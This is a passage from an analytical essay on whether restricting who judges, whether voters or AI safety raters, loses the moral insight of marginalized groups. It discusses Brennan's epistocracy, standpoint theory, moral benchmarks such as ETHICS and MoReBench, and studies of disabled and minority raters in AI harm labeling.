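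The difference needn't come from prejudice. Ingham and Wiens describe an election in which members of a racial minority are more likely to work in unionized workplaces and so to favor the party linked to the labor movement, which happens to be the better choice. Equal schooling wouldn't remove the problem either. One vote almost never decides an election, so many of the people who bother to study politics may be partisans looking for arguments to support their side. Ingham and Wiens don't conclude that epistocratic voters would do worse, or claim to have defended universal suffrage.

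### A second kind of competence

Estlund only suspects that something could go wrong, and standpoint theory suggests what it might be. The philosopher Olga Lenczewska argues that Brennan's idea of competence is too narrow, because people can also be competent through firsthand experience of disadvantage or oppression. She thinks political decisions need both kinds of competence, so a council chosen for competence should include people with either kind.

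On Lenczewska's account, this experience mainly improves people's knowledge of which outcomes are good, and does less for their knowledge of how to achieve them. Brennan makes a similar distinction when he says that people who fail his exam may know which outcomes would serve them. An economist can estimate how many parents would take jobs if the state cut their benefits. But whether those jobs would justify leaving the other parents short of food is a moral question, and an economics exam doesn't test people's ability to answer it. Parents who have gone short of food may at least be better judges of how bad that is.

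The voters who pass could presumably ask those parents, but Bhatia explains in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* why they might not. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement usually want to think of themselves as good, so they have a reason to avoid finding out too much about it. Bhatia calls this epistemic avoidance and supports it with an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang. One player, the "dictator", chooses between two ways of dividing money with another player. When dictators know that taking slightly less would give the other player much more, many take less. In another version, they see only their own payoffs but can reveal the other player's for free by clicking a button. More of them then take the larger payoff, and most of those who act selfishly never click.

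This experiment didn't compare privileged people with anyone else, so it is evidence of a temptation that most people probably feel. Bhatia expects more avoidance among the privileged because they have more to lose by looking. In one of Bhatia's examples, Catherine, a white middle-class mother, has saved for years to move to a suburb where her child can attend a better school. The school is almost entirely white, though she prefers integrated schools in principle. If she thought hard about what such moves do to the children left behind, she would have to stop seeing herself either as a fair person or as a devoted mother.

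Catherine could still get full marks on an exam about school segregation, because epistemic avoidance is compatible with knowing the facts. A person may know them and acknowledge the injustice when someone asks, but avoid conversations that would make her dwell on it and not think of it when she votes. An exam prompts her to think about the injustice, so it can't show whether she avoids doing so the rest of the time.

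### Whether informed voters would do better anyway

Defenders of epistocracy can accept all this and still say that informed voters would serve disadvantaged people better. A tenant may know what a rent increase does to a family yet support a rent freeze that leads landlords to sell, leaving her children with nowhere to rent. The surveys on the racial wealth gap also showed that people can badly misjudge facts about their own group. Voters who have studied economics may well make fewer mistakes about the effects of policies.

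Brennan adds that voters mostly choose what they think is good for the country, not what is good for themselves. But Kogelmann looked at the studies Brennan cites and found that unselfish voters aren't necessarily moral ones. In one study, self-interest did little to explain why white Americans opposed busing children to integrated schools. Racial intolerance and political conservatism explained it better.

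In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan gives the example of Louisiana, whose voters repeatedly elected politicians who supported the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation. He suggests that the state's university professors might have passed juster laws, even if they were less diverse than the electorate. Perhaps they would have, but for much of that period Louisiana kept nearly all its Black citizens from voting. The comparison is therefore between two mostly white groups, and it doesn't show whether professors would have done better than an electorate that included the people the laws targeted.

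Even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that what the informed voters know is worth more than the lost judgments, without recovering any of them.

### Whether a survey could recover what is lost

Brennan's most ingenious answer is what he calls enlightened preference voting (Brennan 2020, *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*). Everyone votes, and the government then corrects the result by estimating what the public would want if it were fully informed, adjusting for demographic differences. In a simple version that Kogelmann describes, people who pass a test also cast the votes of people in their demographic group who fail.

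Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether it is unjust to stop someone's benefits for missing an appointment. Each voter takes a test of political knowledge, and the government adjusts for whether they have ever claimed benefits.

| Voters | Test result | Number | Think the rule is unjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never claimed | Passed | 350 | 40% |
| Never claimed | Failed | 350 | 46% |
| Have claimed | Passed | 30 | 60% |
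| Have claimed | Failed | 270 | 90% |

In an ordinary vote, 56 percent would call the rule unjust. Among the people who passed, only 42 percent would. The corrected vote gives claimants their full 30 percent share of the electorate, so the result is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%,

and the rule stays. The correction has restored the claimants' share of the vote by replacing the judgments of 270 claimants with those of 30 others.

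This may be an improvement if many of the 270 believed that the rule stops benefits forever, when it stops them for a week. But perhaps most of the 30 claimed for a month after university, while the others relied on benefits for years. In that case the government would be mistaking the effect of experience for the effect of ignorance and removing it. It could adjust for how long people had claimed, but only if somebody thought to ask, so Estlund's worry about faults that nobody has thought of applies here too.

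Brennan ranks eight political systems by how much extra power they give advantaged people. Enlightened preference voting gives them the least. A lottery that picks citizens at random and pays them to train before they vote ranks second, and an exam for voters ranks last, behind democracy with either compulsory or voluntary voting. For collecting moral evidence, the lottery looks better than enlightened preference voting, since claimants would take part in roughly their true proportion and vote on their own judgment. The remaining risk is that the training teaches them the views of whoever designed it.

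Consultation would be simpler. Mill thought illiterate people should not have the vote but could still influence those who did. Bhatia accepts that other people can sometimes judge our interests better than we can, but holds that they need to talk to us first. Our circumstances change in ways outsiders don't notice, and a plan may fail because nobody knew what we were afraid of. For example, a patient who dreads needles may stay away from a clinic that offers only injections.

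Bhatia doubts that consultation would work once the state had labeled people incompetent. Miller, in one of Bhatia's examples, understands his own economic interests and has useful things to say about taxes, but he fails the exam because he doesn't know how the government is organized. Someone who can brake but can't steer shouldn't drive, but Miller's partial knowledge is still useful. After the exam, other people have a reason to take him less seriously, and he may come to doubt himself. Bhatia cites research in which prejudiced people were more likely to discriminate when they felt their views were objective, and an exam certificate might well produce that feeling.

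The label of incompetence probably discredits people's moral judgments more than their factual claims. A survey might find that a third of claimants missed their appointments because the letters came late, and that 90 percent think the rule is unjust. Officials can check the first finding against postal records. Voters selected for their superior competence could accept that finding and disregard the second because the claimants had failed the test.

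### Whether democracy has the same problem

In democracies, richer and better-educated people vote more often, even where voting is compulsory. Brennan argues that anyone troubled by the demographic objection should therefore be troubled by democracy too. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, the paper from which he adapted this argument, concludes that the objection is much weaker than it seems. His point about turnout is fair, but it concerns unequal power and would apply even if nonvoters had no knowledge that voters lacked.

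Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, addresses the objection about hidden error. Any group that gains power might have hidden faults, even one that democrats want to include. For example, some reformers want to give young people more power because they have a greater stake in the future, but young people might also be less mature. If a possible fault is enough to reject a proposal, the objection protects whatever system already exists. Gibbons points out that it would even have counted against one of Mill's arguments for giving women the vote, which was that they would help improve public decisions.

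Mulligan uses the same symmetry against Estlund. He argues that an objection that rules out democracy as well as epistocracy must be flawed, since most of us believe some government is legitimate. Estlund accepts part of the symmetry. He says his argument also defeats any claim that victims of injustice deserve more votes because of their special insight, and he mentions the damage that may come with such insight. He can therefore use the objection to reject Brennan's exam, but he would have to defend equal votes another way, such as by appealing to fairness.

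The symmetry is weaker when we have evidence about a particular fault. The emergency care providers who misjudged life with a spinal cord injury had passed demanding exams, and we know something about the direction of their error. We have no such evidence about Estlund's puritans. So Gibbons's argument seems right about suspicions without evidence, but one can still argue, one question at a time, that a particular group's judgment is missing.

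### Rule by people who understand oppression

Standpoint epistocracy is a proposal that competent people should rule, with competence defined as a developed understanding of oppression, regardless of what they know about economics. These people might sit in a chamber like Britain's House of Lords. The chamber would include activists from community groups and could block laws. Unlike Lenczewska's council, it would not reserve places for people with the usual academic training.

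Its defenders say that these rulers would lose less than Brennan's. The rulers could hire economists, and would know when they needed one because they have had to learn how powerful people think. The defenders add that the rulers would be more varied, because there are many ways of being disadvantaged and only a few of being very privileged. The proposal would use the rulers' moral judgments as well as their factual knowledge, since they would choose society's goals as well as the means. But it also assumes that understanding oppression makes people better judges of school curricula, immigration and public spending. The evidence about recognizing particular wrongs is not enough to support that assumption.

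It would also be difficult to find people who have the standpoint, since belonging to a marginalized group isn't enough. Multiple-choice questions would be easy to answer insincerely, so the proposal is to use long written answers to detailed scenarios, or a selection committee of people from community groups who already have the standpoint. But someone has to choose the first committee. At Elsabeth's college, a committee drawn from the 30 students who found the back entrance demeaning would be marking the answers, and might fail the 70 who accepted it.

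Kogelmann raises a further problem for any test that relies on outward signs. If volunteers tend to be moral and the state therefore gives them the vote, people who want power will start volunteering, and volunteering will eventually become weak evidence of good morals. Community activism could lose its value as a sign in the same way if it led to a seat in a powerful chamber. Supporters of standpoint epistocracy would reassess members regularly, partly because holding power might weaken the members' standpoint, but the reassessment would also need a reliable test.

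### Testing moral competence

Kogelmann considers whether an exam could test moral knowledge directly. Examiners couldn't just ask whether eating meat is wrong, because moral experts disagree. They could ask candidates to explain moral theories and apply them to cases, and Kogelmann thinks a good performance would reasonably suggest some moral knowledge. But such an exam would favor people who had studied philosophy. A woman who sees at once that having to discuss benefits at an open counter humiliates people might score badly because she has never heard of utilitarianism. An exam also couldn't show whether candidates want to do what is right, since anyone can claim to.

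In a 1951 paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", John Rawls tried to describe competent moral judges without first deciding which moral judgments are correct. On his account, a competent judge

- has at least normal intelligence;
- knows what an average intelligent person would know about the world and the usual consequences of actions, as well as the facts of the case;
- is reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being open to changing their mind, and allowing for their own prejudices;
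- has a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests that are in conflict, either from experience or through imagination.

A standpoint theorist could welcome the last requirement, which an economics exam ignores. Rawls also rejected in advance any view that gives one race or class a monopoly on knowledge of justice. He wanted to define competence by traits known to help people find things out. Most standpoint theorists could accept this too, since they think marginalized people's experience helps them find things out.

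The difficulty comes from Rawls's further conditions on which judgments to count. As far as possible, the judge must not stand to gain from the judgment, and there should be evidence that other competent judges have reached the same one in similar cases. The first condition would exclude a claimant's judgment that the benefits rule is unjust, because she would gain if it were abolished. It ought to exclude many taxpayers too, since they save money if the rule stays, but each saves so little that nobody may notice their interest in it. The second condition works against whoever sees a wrong first. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano could not have pointed to many respected judges who had called for the abolition of slavery itself.

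The philosophers Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin have criticized several influential accounts of moral justification because, in an unequal world, they can easily be used to rationalize the moral claims of people with more power. Rawls's account is open to the same criticism, because somebody has to decide who is reasonable and which prejudices a judge has failed to allow for. A claimant who is angry about the counter may seem less reasonable than the official who runs it. In Rawls's defense, he was looking for judgments secure enough to use in testing moral principles, not deciding who should have a vote. It makes sense to start with judgments that few people dispute, as long as nobody treats the ones left out as mistakes.

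### Who writes the answer key for a machine

AI researchers face this problem when they build a moral benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an early one, ETHICS, in 2020. They paid online workers to write and label short scenarios, then removed those on which the workers disagreed too much. This was a sensible way to test widely shared moral judgments, but it can leave out a minority's judgment in two ways. If four out of five labelers must agree and only one of the five has ever claimed benefits, the other four can outvote her. If all five must agree, the question is removed from the benchmark when she disagrees.

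MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, relies on experts instead. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about its 1,000 moral scenarios should include or avoid. A model can get credit for noticing a consideration or weighing a trade-off well, so its score doesn't depend on one final verdict. This is fairer to models that reach unusual conclusions, but they can get credit only for considerations that the experts thought of. If a scenario concerns the benefits counter and none of its criteria mention the shame of describing your debts in front of a queue, a model gets no credit for raising it.

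Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2026 that evaluators should check whether a model bases its answers on morally relevant considerations, and should allow for reasonable disagreement among people with different values. A test that accepts several answers is less likely to penalize a minority view. But someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and a group can be left out of that decision too.

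Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each about whether a practice is wrong, and 15 answers in the key are incorrect because the people who wrote it share a blind spot. One model answers 95 questions correctly, including those 15, so it matches the key on 80 and scores 80 percent. Another model makes the same 15 mistakes as the key and 5 more. It answers only 80 questions correctly, but it matches the key on 95 and scores 95 percent.

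Adding more questions won't help if the same people write the answers. Brennan would let the public decide democratically what counts as competence to vote, which would give marginalized people some say over his exam, though the majority could outvote them. Benchmark developers could instead ask people from the groups each question concerns to answer it separately and give their reasons, then review every question where those answers differ from the key. In the example, the better model has 20 answers marked wrong, but 15 of them are right. If only the people who wrote the key review those answers, they will probably mark all 20 wrong again.

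## Experiments on who labels harm

Collecting separate answers from the people a question concerns is useful only if those answers contain information that other people's answers lack. Researchers have tested this mainly with offensive comments, chatbot conversations and images, because AI companies need many labels for such material. Calling something harmful isn't quite the same as calling it wrong, but a rater who says that a remark demeans disabled people is still applying a moral concept to a case, which marginalized people may do better than others.

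### Disabled raters and ableist comments

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 of them as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. In about two thirds of the ableist comments, the prejudice was only implicit, as when someone praised a blind person's fashion sense as amazing for a person who can't see. The researchers asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score some of the 200 comments from 1 to 10 for ableism. Four AI models from 2024 also scored the comments.

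| Who scored the comments | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

The disabled raters scored the ableist comments almost a point higher than the non-disabled raters did, and scored the other comments about the same. A lower threshold for calling things ableist should have raised the disabled raters' averages for both kinds of comment. Claude's scores look more like the result of a low threshold, since they are more than a point above the disabled raters' for both kinds.

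One commenter wrote, in capital letters, that an old word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude scored the comment 6.6 for ableism, but the disabled raters gave it 1.33 and explained that the writer was objecting to the slur. Disabled participants could also be more forgiving than the models. When someone wrote that they prayed God would take away a person's wheelchair, Gemini labeled the comment extremely malicious. A disabled participant thought that people who say this may just not realize that someone can need a wheelchair permanently.

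Some participants supplied facts in their explanations. In response to a comment that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light, one participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some vision. Anyone could easily look this up, but a sighted rater might not think to.

The scores for the other 25 comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because most were easy to judge. Some had nothing to do with disability, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, which even someone with a fairly low threshold wouldn't call ableist. A harder test would include awkward but harmless remarks, such as a shop assistant asking a wheelchair user whether she wants something from the top shelf. If disabled raters scored those low too, it would be much clearer that they were distinguishing ableist remarks from others and not just objecting more readily.

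### Where the comments came from

The bigger problem is how the researchers found the ableist comments. They searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, and added examples that disabled people had described in earlier research. So disabled people helped decide which comments counted as ableist. If some of them had complained about a harmless remark, it could have entered the set as ableist, and raters who shared the complaint would have looked perceptive.

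The 130 raters were presumably not the people who had originally complained, so the experiment still shows that disabled people recognize what other disabled people object to and take it more seriously than non-disabled people do. The complaints are therefore unlikely to have been just the reactions of a few sensitive individuals. But members of a group can also share a mistake, like the officials with the same blind spot in the panel example.

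The models' scores are another reason for caution. GPT-4 Turbo's average ratings for the two kinds of comment differed slightly more than the disabled raters' did. This probably does not mean that it understood ableism better than they did, especially since disabled participants who read the models' explanations found them generic and sometimes wrong. The difference between the averages measures how well a rater reproduces the researchers' classification, which a model may be able to do without understanding why anyone complained.

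### In-group and out-group raters

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment at Google DeepMind that used conversations in which testers had tried to get a chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Raters from the targeted group (in-group raters) judged most of the conversations. For comparison, the researchers also collected judgments from raters outside the group (out-group raters).

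In-group raters thought that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule against hate speech in 50 percent of cases, and out-group raters in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The paper's text gives an out-group figure of 30 percent for the two rules combined, but its own tables put it at 38 or 39.)

On their own, these percentages can't show who judged better, because nobody knew which conversations contained hate speech. Only 17 percent of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations. Matched raters were also told in their instructions that members of a group are best at assessing harm to it because of their lived experience. This may have affected the result, since someone who is told she was chosen for her special insight may look harder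 for something to report.

The raters' written reasons are more informative. Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of them and found that in-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more willing to excuse the chatbot if it had added a disclaimer, but they also seemed to object more often when it failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If in-group raters just had a lower threshold for objecting, they should have objected more often to that as well.

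The disabled raters in the other experiment also reacted strongly to positive stereotypes. On average, they rated the toxicity of a comment saying that autism is a gift because it makes people smart at 9.67 out of 10, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Praise seems a good place to look for an advantage in applying concepts, because someone who has never received such praise may notice only the friendly tone.

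Some disagreements had more to do with how raters interpreted the rule than with their experience. In one case, a chatbot had written a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice. One rater argued that a story can describe discrimination without promoting it, while other raters counted fiction containing stereotypes as a violation. Belonging to the group in the story doesn't obviously help a rater decide what "promote" means.

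### Thirty groups and a thousand images

Google DeepMind later ran a much larger experiment called DIVE. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain and divided them into 30 groups by gender, generation and ethnicity. The experiment used 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the request that produced it. A request for "a group of typical scientists", for example, might produce an image of only white men. Each rater scored about 50 images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

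The groups differed slightly. If we pick a Black rater and a White rater at random, the chance that the Black rater gives the higher score for harm to self is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the two averages would be about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. For a woman and a man, the chance is 0.55. For someone from Generation Z and someone from Generation X, it is 0.503, which is statistically detectable in a dataset this large but makes no practical difference.

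Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.26 among Black raters and highest, at 0.33, among Black raters in Generation Z. So it is hard to predict from a rater's race and age how she will judge a particular image. However, the researchers had favored images that earlier raters disagreed about, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

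White raters gave the images an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves but 1.15 for harm to others, which is close to the 1.20 that Black raters gave for harm to themselves. On average, White raters seem to have known that other people would mind these images more than they did themselves. This fits Dror's view that outsiders can know a good deal about harms they don't suffer. But the averages could match even if White raters were often wrong about which images people would mind, and "other people" doesn't specifically mean Black people.

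Small average differences can affect what a panel decides. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6 percent) that panels without them passed. For each type of image, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 that panels of men passed. These figures compare panels made up entirely of one group with panels that exclude it, so adding a single member of the group would change fewer decisions.

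### Raters who apply a written policy

AI companies often train raters to apply a written safety policy. Five of these policy raters had already judged every image in DIVE, and 24 percent of the images received a majority verdict of unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the most common score among the diverse raters. By that standard, the policy raters missed a large share of the biased images and a smaller share of the violent and sexually explicit ones. Two automated filters also did badly on bias.

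This looks like good evidence that training people to follow a policy can leave a gap, but the figure of 24 percent depends heavily on how the researchers chose the images. In the original collection of more than 5,000, a majority of the policy raters called about 53 percent unsafe. The researchers then chose a thousand by looking for images that divided opinion, including 366 that their submitters considered unsafe and all five policy raters considered safe. The policy raters therefore look more lenient in this experiment than they were on the full collection.

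The comparison has two further problems. First, it counts a policy rater as wrong whenever she disagrees with the crowd's most common view, although the crowd may be mistaken. Second, nobody recorded the policy raters' race, age or gender. If they were mostly White, their background might explain the missed bias just as well as the policy does. The researchers could separate the two explanations by training a random half of each of the 30 groups to apply the policy.

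### Good raters by whose answer key?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the DIVE scores to find out how well different groups of raters responded to the severity of a harm, using two criteria for a good rater.

The first is that her higher scores should indicate a greater chance that an image is unsafe. They do if, according to the answer key, 10 percent of the images she scores as 1 are unsafe, along with 30 percent of her 2s, 60 percent of her 3s and 90 percent of her 4s. If the share is 50 percent for her 2s, 3s and 4s alike, we learn no more from a 4 than from a 2.

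The second is that she should score unsafe images higher than safe ones. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues calculate

P(she scores a safe image below *s*) × P(she scores an unsafe image exactly *s*)

for each possible score *s*, and add up the results. The total is the chance that she gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

The researchers scored raters on both measures against two answer keys. When they used the verdicts of the rest of the crowd, the groups of Black raters did worst on both measures. When they used the policy raters' verdicts, the Black raters no longer came last. Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure, though they scored unsafe images above safe ones about as often as other groups did.

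The Black raters' scores were the same in both analyses. A company that kept only the raters who best matched its answer key would have dismissed more Black raters if the key came from the crowd than if it came from the company's policy raters. The officials in the panel example made this kind of mistake when they scored the claimant against their own verdicts.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may perceive severity differently from historically marginalized groups, and that the written policy may cover harms to those groups more thoroughly. This is plausible, but we would see the same pattern if the Black raters were less accurate than the crowd and the policy raters happened to share some of their errors. The researchers advise against using their measures to exclude groups, and suggest choosing the most responsive raters within each group instead.

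They also analyzed an older set of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Measured against the rest of the crowd, higher scores from religious raters and from LGBTQ raters were less reliable signs of severity. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best overall. The people who collected the comments had suggested that young people are more familiar with the websites' slang. If that explains the result, the young raters' advantage came from experience but had nothing to do with oppression.

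### When raters come from different cultures

Most of these raters lived in the United States. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for datasets that recorded raters' countries as well as their age, gender or ethnicity, and found only eight. They then tested whether cultural background helped predict ratings after controlling for the other characteristics.

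Culture was defined using a map based on surveys of values around the world. The map places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Adding a rater's cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, though not in DIVE. In those six, it explained on average less than 5 percent of the remaining differences between raters. Most of the variation was between individuals, as it was in DIVE.

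Saakyan and colleagues also divided the map into four quarters and looked for items that people in only one quarter would probably consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of the items fit this pattern. A company that recruited nobody from the relevant quarter would have passed them as safe. The researchers counted an item if the pattern was more likely than not, but when they required a probability of 70 percent, the share fell to about 3 percent.

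Two of their examples show why not every such item should be treated as a harm that other people missed. One comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and wondered how many decades it would take to wise up. All five raters from countries with traditional and self-expressive values called it harmful, and none of the eight from secular and self-expressive countries did. The other comment congratulated Uganda on fighting back against homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular and self-expressive countries called it harmful, but only one of the five from secular countries more concerned with survival did.

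A company benefits from knowing that the first comment will offend many people in traditional societies. But the comment criticizes a very powerful institution, and the offense it causes is weak evidence that nobody should write it. In the second case, a standpoint theorist would want to hear from gay Ugandans, but the raters came from five other countries. A dataset can therefore cover many cultures and still leave out the people with the most relevant experience.

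### Disabled judges who preferred the AI

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports a result that seems to count against the value of in-group raters. The researchers had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people at work or doing everyday tasks. In one story, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels a sense of accomplishment. A third of the participants thought this was ableist because it praised her for something ordinary.

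The researchers recruited 110 disabled people who had some training in disability or diversity issues, and gave each of them a story about someone with a similar disability. They marked any ableist phrases, explained what was wrong with them and rewrote the sentences. The researchers combined the participants' answers into one set of annotations for each story, and GPT-4o produced another. Just over 100 other disabled people then judged both sets.

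On average, the judges agreed with 72.3 percent of the annotations in each set. Overall, 43.9 percent preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4 percent preferred those from disabled people, and the rest had no preference. Many found the AI's version clearer and more consistent. The judges believed that both sets came from an AI, so the idea of a machine telling them about disability doesn't explain their preference.

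The disabled annotators were at a disadvantage, though. The researchers had told them to write in an objective tone, like a spell checker, and not to say "I" or give examples from their own lives. This made their answers easier to combine, but it excluded the kind of evidence that Vanello thinks only people who have suffered a wrong can provide. GPT-4o also drafted the combined explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited. Some judges complained that the result was wordy and that the corrections didn't match the explanations, problems that could easily arise from merging several people's answers.

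The disabled annotators didn't agree much with each other either. Their agreement on which sentences were ableist ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. A phrase went into the combined version if two of the 15 or more annotators had marked it for similar reasons. Some of these annotations may have reflected a view that most of the group rejected, so it isn't surprising that other disabled people didn't prefer them.

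Much of GPT-4o's information about ableism also presumably came from disabled people's writing. In that respect the model resembles Jane, Dror's imagined expert on the Black civil rights movement. The result suggests that a machine can produce statements of a group's familiar complaints that are at least as clear as those of the group's own members under these restrictions. It doesn't show that the machine would have identified those complaints before anyone had written them down. A model trained only on texts from before 1974 might not have done much better than Carmita Wood's colleagues.

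Some of the judges said they had learned from the exercise. One autistic participant finally had an explanation for language that had always bothered them. Another, who had been disabled for several years, realized that they still held many negative ideas about disability. The achievement thesis would predict this kind of learning, and it means that a disabled person's first reaction to a sentence may differ from the one she would have after talking it over with others. Smith and colleagues seem to have chosen annotators with training partly for this reason, but most labeling projects only ask people to tick a box.

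### What the work costs raters

People who label abuse of their own group have to read a great deal of it. Researchers try to make this less distressing, but their precautions can affect the results. Phutane and colleagues asked participants to imagine that "a person with a disability" was reading each comment, so that they wouldn't have to think of it as aimed at themselves. The researchers also let participants skip questions and told them where to find mental health support. In DIVE, raters first saw only the written request and could then decide whether to look at the image.

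In DIVE, the chance of a Black rater giving a higher score than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53 when the question was about harm to other people. If disabled raters react in the same way, asking them about an imaginary person may have hidden some of the difference between them and non-disabled raters. Asking them about harm to themselves may be more informative, but it may also be more painful for them.

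People can also avoid the distress by not taking part. DIVE recruited only people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content. Someone who has been attacked because of her race has a good reason to refuse. If she does, the experiment loses a person who may know more than most about the effects of racist images. The remaining raters probably mind such images less.

Smith and colleagues point out that it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language, even for pay. This creates a dilemma for a company, because the more it learns from in-group raters, the more reason it has to show them abuse. It could ask other people to handle obvious cases, such as slurs and threats, and consult in-group raters only about the rest. But the people doing the first round would have to recognize which comments needed a second look, and they are most likely to miss the implicitly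 abusive ones. The company could reduce this risk by also sending in-group raters a small random sample of the comments that passed the first round.

### Better judgment or just different judgment

To show that one group judges better than another, researchers need correct answers that come from neither group. They can get these for some questions of fact. For example, they could show raters old comments from an online forum, ask them to predict whether the person addressed replied, complained to a moderator or never posted again, and check the predictions against the forum's records. If disabled raters predicted people's reactions to ableist comments more accurately than non-disabled raters did, and didn't just predict more complaints, this would show that they know more about what such comments do to people.

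It is harder to test how well people apply moral concepts, but having them exchange reasons would help. Researchers could draw comments at random from discussions about disability, so that the selection didn't depend on who had complained. Suppose disabled and non-disabled raters disagree about 100 of them. Both groups write down their reasons, an editor removes anything that reveals who wrote what, and everyone reads the reasons and rates the comments again. If the non-disabled raters change their minds about 50 comments and the disabled raters about 10, that is evidence that the disabled raters judged better the first time. If it is the other way around, many of the disabled raters' original objections were probably false alarms.

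The editor would also need to put all the reasons into the same plain style. The judges who preferred GPT-4o's annotations had agreed with both sets equally, so good writing can evidently win people over when the content is no better. Even if the style is the same, people can change their minds because of a bad argument. The researchers should therefore check any factual claims in the reasons and ask everyone to rate the comments again a month later, when the effect of a clever phrase may have worn off. They could also run a second version that keeps the personal stories, to find out how much the editing removed.

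The same experiment could help settle whether outsiders can catch up, as Dror thinks and Walter and Mossner deny. After reading the reasons for several hundred comments, the non-disabled raters could label a new set without help. If they then agreed with disabled raters about as much as disabled raters agree with one another, Dror's view would look more likely. If they kept missing the same kind of remark, such as praise for making coffee, that would be better evidence for Walter and Mossner's view than any imagined case.

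Exchanging reasons would probably do less to settle disagreements about basic principles. People who rated the comment about Uganda might come to agree about what the writer meant and what such campaigns do to gay Ugandans. Some could still think the writer should be free to say it, and others that a decent website would take it down.

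## How training and automated judging can lose minority judgments

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) describes how raters usually work alone and give verdicts without reasons, and how the developer then settles disagreements by majority vote or averaging. A judgment that only some raters would make can be lost at several points in this process, often without anyone deciding to ignore it.

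Suppose a chatbot congratulates a wheelchair user on getting to the supermarket by herself, and 12 percent of the company's raters are disabled. If every rater judged the reply, 80 percent of the disabled raters and 15 percent of the others would call it harmful. These numbers are illustrative, and the disabled raters who object could be mistaken, but the company would presumably want to know about the split.

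### Recruitment, guidelines and filters

The company sends each reply to five raters chosen at random. The chance that none of them is disabled is

0.88⁵ = 0.53,

so no disabled rater ever sees 53 percent of the replies.

The guidelines can prevent disabled raters who do see this reply from recording their judgment of it. If the company defines harmful content as insults and threats, a rater who finds the congratulation demeaning has to mark it acceptable. Because her label follows the guidelines, nobody can tell from it what she thought of the reply.

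Companies also want to get rid of careless raters, and one way to find them is to check how often each rater agrees with the majority. Suppose disabled and non-disabled raters both match the majority on 90 percent of ordinary replies, and a fifth of the replies in the check are like the congratulation. A non-disabled rater will match the majority on

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 89 percent

of the replies, and a disabled rater on

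0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 76 percent.

If the company dismisses everyone below 80 percent, it will keep the typical non-disabled rater and lose the typical disabled one, although both were equally careful. The remaining raters will agree with each other more, which may look like better quality.

### Votes, averages and rewards

Even if the company dismisses nobody, the share of all raters who would call the reply harmful is only

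0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 23 percent.

A majority vote among many raters will therefore be "not harmful", and adding more raters only makes that result more certain. A panel of five will vote "harmful" by chance only about 8 percent of the time. Reserving one of the five seats for a disabled rater raises that figure to only 9 percent, because she still needs two of the four non-disabled raters to agree with her.

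The company could record the average, 0.23, instead of the majority's answer. This would show that some people objected, but not who they were. A reply would get the same score if 23 percent of disabled raters and 23 percent of everyone else disliked it.

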